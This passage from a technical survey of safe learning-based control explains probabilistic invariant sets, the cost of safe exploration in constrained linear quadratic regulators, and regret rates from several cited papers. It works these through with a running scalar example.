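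The measured results were much better than the bound. On six simulated driving and navigation tasks, five trained policies completed 200 episodes each without a violation. A similar MPC controller with a learned safety classifier instead of a barrier was also safe on five tasks, but only 89.5% of its episodes were safe on the sixth. Three RL algorithms that limit average violations each broke the constraints on at least five tasks, despite training on ten times as many episodes. These figures describe policies after training. Early in training, the new controller often found no input that satisfied the barrier condition and used its recovery mode instead. The paper does not report how many violations occurred during that period.

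### Invariant sets that hold with a probability

Disturbances that follow a normal distribution can be arbitrarily large, so no bounded interval in the running example is invariant in the strict sense. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* by Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) uses a weaker definition. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system inside for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the disturbances in the example have a standard deviation of 0.05, the strongest correction at x = 1 keeps the next state within the limit with a probability of 97.7%. The interval |x| ≤ 1 therefore qualifies for N = 1 and ε = 0.05.

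Hashimoto and colleagues compute such sets without knowing the dynamics. They assume that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and input, with unknown weights. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it uses least squares to estimate the probability of staying in the set until the end, subtracts a margin for statistical error and chooses the input with the highest result. It then removes every state whose final estimate is below 1 − ε and repeats the process on the smaller set until no more states are removed. For continuous states, the algorithm runs on a grid and subtracts another margin for the grid spacing.

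The proof shows that, with a chosen confidence η, one round of this calculation keeps no state that it should have removed, provided the set was fixed before the data were examined. But the algorithm uses the data to search for the set, so a set may pass because of lucky measurements. To avoid this, Hashimoto and colleagues propose finding a candidate set with one dataset and testing it once with a second, independent dataset. A set that passes this test has the stated property with confidence η.

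A learner can then explore with a shield that allows only inputs certified as safe for the current set. When a larger set passes the test, it replaces the old one. The designer must provide the first safe set. If the repeated updates don't use fresh test data, the paper describes them only as "a practical data-driven shielding template". It illustrates the approach with a numerical experiment.

Even with fresh data, the guarantees weaken over repeated updates and steps. If η is 95%, the chance of accepting at least one wrong set in ten updates is guaranteed only to be at most 50%. The shield is simplest with N = 1, but ε then applies to each step, so ε = 0.01 guarantees only a 37% chance of staying in the set for 100 steps. The test data must also come from a fixed policy with fresh restarts, which is easier to arrange for a robot that repeats a task than for a plant that runs continuously.

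## What safe exploration costs: learning a constrained linear regulator

Constraints protect a machine while its controller explores, but they also limit what the controller can learn, because it gets no data from the states and inputs it must avoid. Researchers have measured this effect on one of the simplest learning problems in control, a linear system with a quadratic cost.

### The regulator and its regret

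The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) keeps the state of the system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w close to zero at the lowest average cost. Each step costs

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The matrices Q and R weight the penalties on deviations and control effort. With both weights equal to 1, the penalty for each step in the running example is x² + u². Without constraints, the best policy is u = −Kx, where a standard equation gives K (about 0.79 in the example). With constraints, no such equation gives the best policy, even for a known model, so researchers usually look for the best controller of some simpler type.

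Regret is the extra cost of having to learn:

regret = learner's total cost over T steps − T × average cost of a comparison controller that knows the system

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra cost per step falls towards zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret of order √T is 1,000 after a million steps, and regret of order T^(2/3) is 10,000. Cutting the average extra cost tenfold takes 100 times as many steps with √T regret and 1,000 times as many with T^(2/3) regret.

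Schiffer and Janson (2025) explain in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that √T is the best possible regret rate without constraints, and that several algorithms achieve it. For constrained problems, the rate means little unless we know the comparison controller, since regret can be low either because the learner is good or because the comparison controller is poor.

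### Data from injected noise

Data collected under a good controller may not identify the parameters that the learner needs. Suppose the strength b of the input in the running example is also unknown, so that x⁺ = ax + bu + w. Under the policy u = −0.7x, the next state is (a − 0.7b)x + w. This equals 0.5x + w for the true values a = 1.2 and b = 1, but also for a = 1.9 and b = 2, so no amount of data from this policy can distinguish the two pairs.

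Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, therefore add bounded random noise η to the input of a safe controller and estimate A and B by least squares. In the example, the response to η reveals b. They prove that after enough steps the estimation error is, with high probability, at most of the order

C_u (σ_w/σ_η) √((n + m)/T)

times a logarithmic factor. Here σ_w and σ_η are the sizes of the disturbance and of the injected noise, n and m are the numbers of states and inputs, and C_u measures how strongly the controller's inputs react to disturbances. Halving the error takes twice the noise or four times the data. For example, if the disturbance is uniform within ±0.1 and the noise within ±0.05, the standard error of b is about 0.1 after 400 steps. It falls to 0.05 with noise of ±0.1 or with 1,600 steps.

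The constraints limit the noise because the controller has to treat it as an additional disturbance. With u = −0.7x + η and noise of up to η̄, the state in the running example can reach 0.2 + 2η̄ and the input 0.14 + 2.4η̄. The input limit of 0.3 therefore allows noise of at most 0.067.

This calculation assumes that a is known. The noise has to be smaller if it is not (the table ignores uncertainty about b):

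| What the controller knows about a | Largest safe noise | Data needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1.0 and 1.4 | 0.020 | 11 times as much |
| Between 1.14 and 1.3 | 0.045 | 2.2 times as much |
| Exactly 1.2 | 0.067 | – |

The learner is slowest at the start, when it knows least. As its model improves, it can explore more, which improves the model faster.

### Designing the response instead of the gain

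Dean and colleagues use system level synthesis to find a controller that leaves room for the noise. This method optimises the effects of a disturbance on all later states and inputs, because the constraints are convex in these effects but not in K. In the running example with u = −0.7x, a disturbance of 1 changes the following states by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. These effects add up to 2, so disturbances of up to 0.1 can move the state by at most 0.2, the same width as the tube in robust MPC. The method needs no invariant set.

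An error in the model acts like a larger disturbance. If a could be wrong by 0.05, the method multiplies this by the total effect of 2 to get τ = 0.1, and enlarges the disturbance by a factor of 1/(1 − τ), or 1.11. The state can then reach 0.222, which is the exact bound for a = 1.25. A fixed disturbance set for |x| ≤ 1 would instead add 0.05 to the disturbance and give a bound of 0.3. If an engineer loosened the state limit to 2, that bound would rise to 0.4, even though the machine had not changed. The new method's bound does not depend on the state limit, but its margins grow with the distance of the starting state from zero.

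After the learning phase, the algorithm designs a final controller with the better model. Its relative extra cost is at most

c(1 + M)ε + M

where ε is the model error and c depends on the system. M is the relative increase in the best controller's cost if it has to meet stricter limits that allow for the model error. If the best controller normally stays away from the limits, M is zero once the error is small enough. If it uses its full limits, M is positive for any error above zero.

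The simulation used a double integrator, in which the input changes a velocity and the velocity changes a position. Position and velocity each had to stay within ±8 and the input within ±4, with disturbances of up to 0.1. The initial model was wrong by up to 0.1. The learning controller injected noise of up to 0.5, although the theorem assumes, for simplicity, that the noise is no larger than the disturbance. Estimation errors fell over time across 400 trials. With model errors of 0.001 and no injected noise, the controller could operate closer to the limits and start from more distant states.

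Dean and colleagues also calculated M for different model errors. At errors of 0.05 or more, the stricter problem had no solution. At 0.03 or less, M was close to zero. The range in which safety was possible but substantially reduced performance was therefore narrow. The 0.05 threshold comes from the proof's stricter limits, but the learning controller itself was feasible with errors of 0.1.

### Why errors cost more near a limit

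Near an unconstrained optimum, small errors raise the cost very little. If K in the running example is 0.094 too low, the average cost rises by 1.8%. Half that error raises it by 0.4%, so the increase is proportional to the square of the error.

Now suppose the state must stay within 0.11, barely more than the largest disturbance. A linear controller must then bring the growth factor a − K down to 0.091, which takes a gain of 1.109. If a is uncertain by 0.01, the gain must be 0.01 higher to be safe, which raises the cost by 0.8%. Halving the uncertainty reduces that increase to 0.4%, so the extra cost now falls only in proportion to the uncertainty.

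This difference explains the two common regret rates. Suppose a learner explores for the first N of T steps, at a fixed extra cost per step, and then applies what it has learned. Its model error after exploring is about 1/√N. If the extra cost of each later step is proportional to the squared error, the regret is about N + T/N. This is lowest when N is about √T, and the regret is then also about √T. If the extra cost is proportional to the error itself, the regret is about N + T/√N, and the best N and the resulting regret are both about T^(2/3).

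### Regret with constraints

Dean and colleagues redesign the controller only once, so their theorem bounds the final controller's cost rather than the regret. In *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021), Li, Das and colleagues update the controller repeatedly during a single run. They divide the run into episodes, each about twice as long as the one before. In an episode of length L, the controller explores with injected noise for about L^(2/3) steps, updates its model, and then runs without noise.

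Switching the noise off after exploring, in the quiet phase, reduces regret to order T^(2/3). If the noise stayed on, the extra cost per step would be about η̄ + 1/(η̄√T), because more noise disturbs the system but improves the model. The best choice would then be η̄ = T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 after a million steps.

The planner tightens the state limits to allow for model error, injected noise and gradual changes in the policy. It also allows for the error from predicting with only a limited number of past disturbances. The margins shrink as the model improves. The input limits always hold, but the state limits hold with a chosen probability because the statistical estimate of the model could be wrong.

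The comparison controller is the best rule u = −Kx that satisfies the constraints for every allowed disturbance. Li and colleagues show that the bound also holds against the tube MPC of Mayne, Seron and Raković, whose long-run average cost equals that of the fixed linear rule used for its tube. However, that MPC can start safely from more distant states.

A linear rule can be a poor standard. Suppose the upper limit in the last example is still 0.11, but the state may fall to −1. The linear rule still needs a gain of 1.109 on both sides, even though only the upper side needs strong corrections. A truncated linear controller instead applies −0.79x and changes the input only when the predicted next state would be too close to a limit. Truncated linear controllers include every safe linear controller, so they are at least as good a standard, and often a much better one.

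Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied such controllers for systems with one state and one input. They found that enforcing the constraints can itself provide "free exploration". With a limit of 0.11 on both sides, the truncated controller in the running example applies −0.79x up to x = 0.025 and 0.01 − 1.2x above it. The data then lie on lines with different slopes, which distinguishes a from b without injected noise. At x = 0.1, the true model predicts a next state of 0.01. A model with b = 2 fits the data near zero equally well but predicts −0.02.

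This works if the disturbances are large enough to push the system into its limits often. The 2024 paper proves regret of order √T in that case and of order T^(2/3) for other disturbances.

The 2025 paper by Schiffer and Janson achieves √T in both cases, with the best truncated linear controller as the standard. The algorithm first explores for about √T steps, which reduces the model error to about T^(−1/4). It then decides which of two situations applies:

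- If the limits rarely matter, it uses the best unconstrained controller and corrects unsafe inputs. For T = 100 million, it has to correct about 1% of the inputs, at an extra cost of about 0.01 each. The total is 10,000, which is √T.
- If the limits often matter, the corrections supply data throughout the run. The error falls as 1/√t after t steps, so even an extra cost proportional to the error adds up to only about √T.

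The proof does not cover systems with several states, where it may take more than one step to return to the safe region. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, prove a √T rate for such systems, but under a weaker constraint, which requires each limit to hold only with a given probability at each step. They also assume that the disturbances follow a normal distribution.

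In a steady state, this turns a limit on the state into a limit on its variance. For example, a normally distributed state with mean zero stays below 1 with at least 95% probability if its standard deviation is at most 0.61. The algorithm first finds the variances and covariances with the lowest cost under an optimistic view of the model. It then mixes them with those of a known safe controller until the result is safe for every plausible model. As data accumulate, it needs less of the safe controller.

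| Work | Comparison controller | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained LQR | Best controller overall | None | √T, the best possible |
| Dean and colleagues | Best linear controller, which may use past states | For every allowed disturbance | Extra cost of final controller falls as 1/√T, plus M |
| Li and colleagues | Best safe rule u = −Kx | For every allowed disturbance | T^(2/3) |
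| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | Best of a class of truncated controllers, one state | On the expected next state | √T with large disturbances, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | Best truncated linear controller, one state | On the expected next state | √T |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Best linear controller under the same constraints | With a given probability per step | √T |

(For bounded disturbances, a limit on the expected next state is equivalent to a limit on the state itself that is wider by the largest disturbance. In the running example, keeping the expected next state within 0.01 keeps the state within 0.11.)

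These results suggest that safety need not make regret grow faster. But for systems with several states and constraints that must hold for every disturbance, the only rate in the table is still T^(2/3). The rates also leave out constant factors, which can matter more than the exponent when a machine runs for a limited time. For instance, the bound by Li and colleagues grows faster than the square of the number of states.

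### When only the cost is unknown

If the controller only has to learn its cost function, the constraints may not slow learning at all. Suppose an occupant's discomfort is the squared difference between the room temperature and an unknown ideal. Ratings of 36 at 20 degrees and 25 at 21 degrees imply an ideal of 26. The controller can learn this without exceeding a limit of 24 degrees. Real ratings are noisy, so it would need more of them, but it could still collect them all within the limit.

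Dogan and colleagues analyse a broader version of this problem with their simplified Berkeley controller. The unknown parameters affect the reward and can also affect a bounded correction to the linear model. The disturbance set is fixed, as in the original Berkeley controller. Safety therefore holds for any estimate, but better estimates cannot relax the constraints.

The comparison controller is an MPC that knows the parameters and plans over the same number of steps as the learner. Planners with different horizons can earn different rewards even with the same knowledge, so regret against a longer-horizon planner would combine the reward lost to learning with the reward lost to planning less far ahead. The comparison controller also has the weaknesses of a short horizon, so low regret does not mean that the learner is close to the best possible controller.

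Even here, the proof of low regret depends on the data. It assumes that if two sets of parameters produce nearly the same rewards under the inputs applied, they are close to each other. The safety theorem does not need this assumption.

### Exciting the system only with safe inputs

Dual control means choosing inputs that both control a system and reveal its parameters. Finding the best balance between the two requires solving a dynamic program, which is too hard for many applications. In *Robust Dual Control MPC with Guaranteed Constraint Satisfaction*, Weiss and Di Cairano (2014) use an approximation that still satisfies the constraints.

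Before the controller starts, they compute the largest set of states that some input can keep invariant for every model in a given range and every allowed disturbance. At each state, the planner may choose only inputs that keep the next state in this set. Among these, it minimises

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + γψ(P)

over its planning horizon. P is the predicted uncertainty of the parameter estimates, and ψ reduces it to one number, such as the sum of the variances. The weight γ depends on the latest prediction error, so the controller explores while its predictions are poor and stops when they are accurate.

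With a growth factor between 1.0 and 1.4 in the running example, the largest invariant set is |x| ≤ 0.5. The planner can choose any input between −0.3 and 0.3 at x = 0, but only inputs between −0.3 and −0.02 at x = 0.3. At x = 0.5, only −0.3 is safe. A controller that adds the same amount of noise in every state can use at most 0.02, because that amount must be safe even in the worst state. Adapting exploration to the state allows much more exploration, but requires computing the invariant set first.

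The search for informative inputs is a non-convex problem, so the solver may fail. Weiss and Di Cairano suggest solving this problem separately, then penalising deviations from its solution in the main planning problem. If the search fails, the main problem still gives a safe input.

A wrong model can still have a small prediction error. If the controller holds the state at 0.2, its model can compensate for an error in the growth factor with a constant push, as in the Berkeley example, and still predict perfectly. The learning term would then disappear too early. If the target later changed, the predictions would become poor and the controller would start exploring again. The constraints would hold throughout, because the invariant set covers the full range of models. But this scheme never shrinks that range, so the learner remains confined to |x| ≤ 0.5 even after it has learned that a is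 1.2 and that all of |x| ≤ 1 is safe.

### How safety and performance share their data

In the proofs, learning what is safe and learning what performs well are separate tasks, but both use the same measurements. The safe set determines which measurements the learner can make, and a controller that updates its model can enlarge the safe set only as far as those measurements allow.

The restriction can greatly increase the data needed to estimate a, because the error of a least-squares estimate is inversely proportional to the typical size of the state. A learner confined to |x| ≤ 0.5 needs about four times as much data for the same accuracy as one that can use |x| ≤ 1 in the same way. It needs these data most at the start, when its safe set is smallest.

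The link does little harm in the long run if the best controller stays further from the limits than the model error requires. The margins then do not affect which controller is best, and M is zero. The link also does little harm if disturbances regularly push the system against its limits, because the corrections then provide the missing variation. Schiffer and Janson showed in 2025 that, for systems with one state, one of these two effects is always strong enough to give the √T rate.

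Both effects require a known safe controller that leaves some room for model error. Li and colleagues assume that the initial model error needs a margin of at most a quarter of that room. If the initial model is worse than this, they suggest running the safe controller first to collect data. An engineer with a good initial model can skip much of this phase, and for a machine that runs for years, the phase is a small fraction of its operation.

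Safe exploration may reduce performance more in other systems than in the LQR, whose target is zero, well inside the limits. If a chemical process runs best exactly at a pressure limit, any uncertainty in its model reduces performance, because the controller must keep the process further from that limit. If its disturbances are also small, normal operation provides little data to reduce the uncertainty, and injecting noise to get more data pushes the process further from its best operating point.
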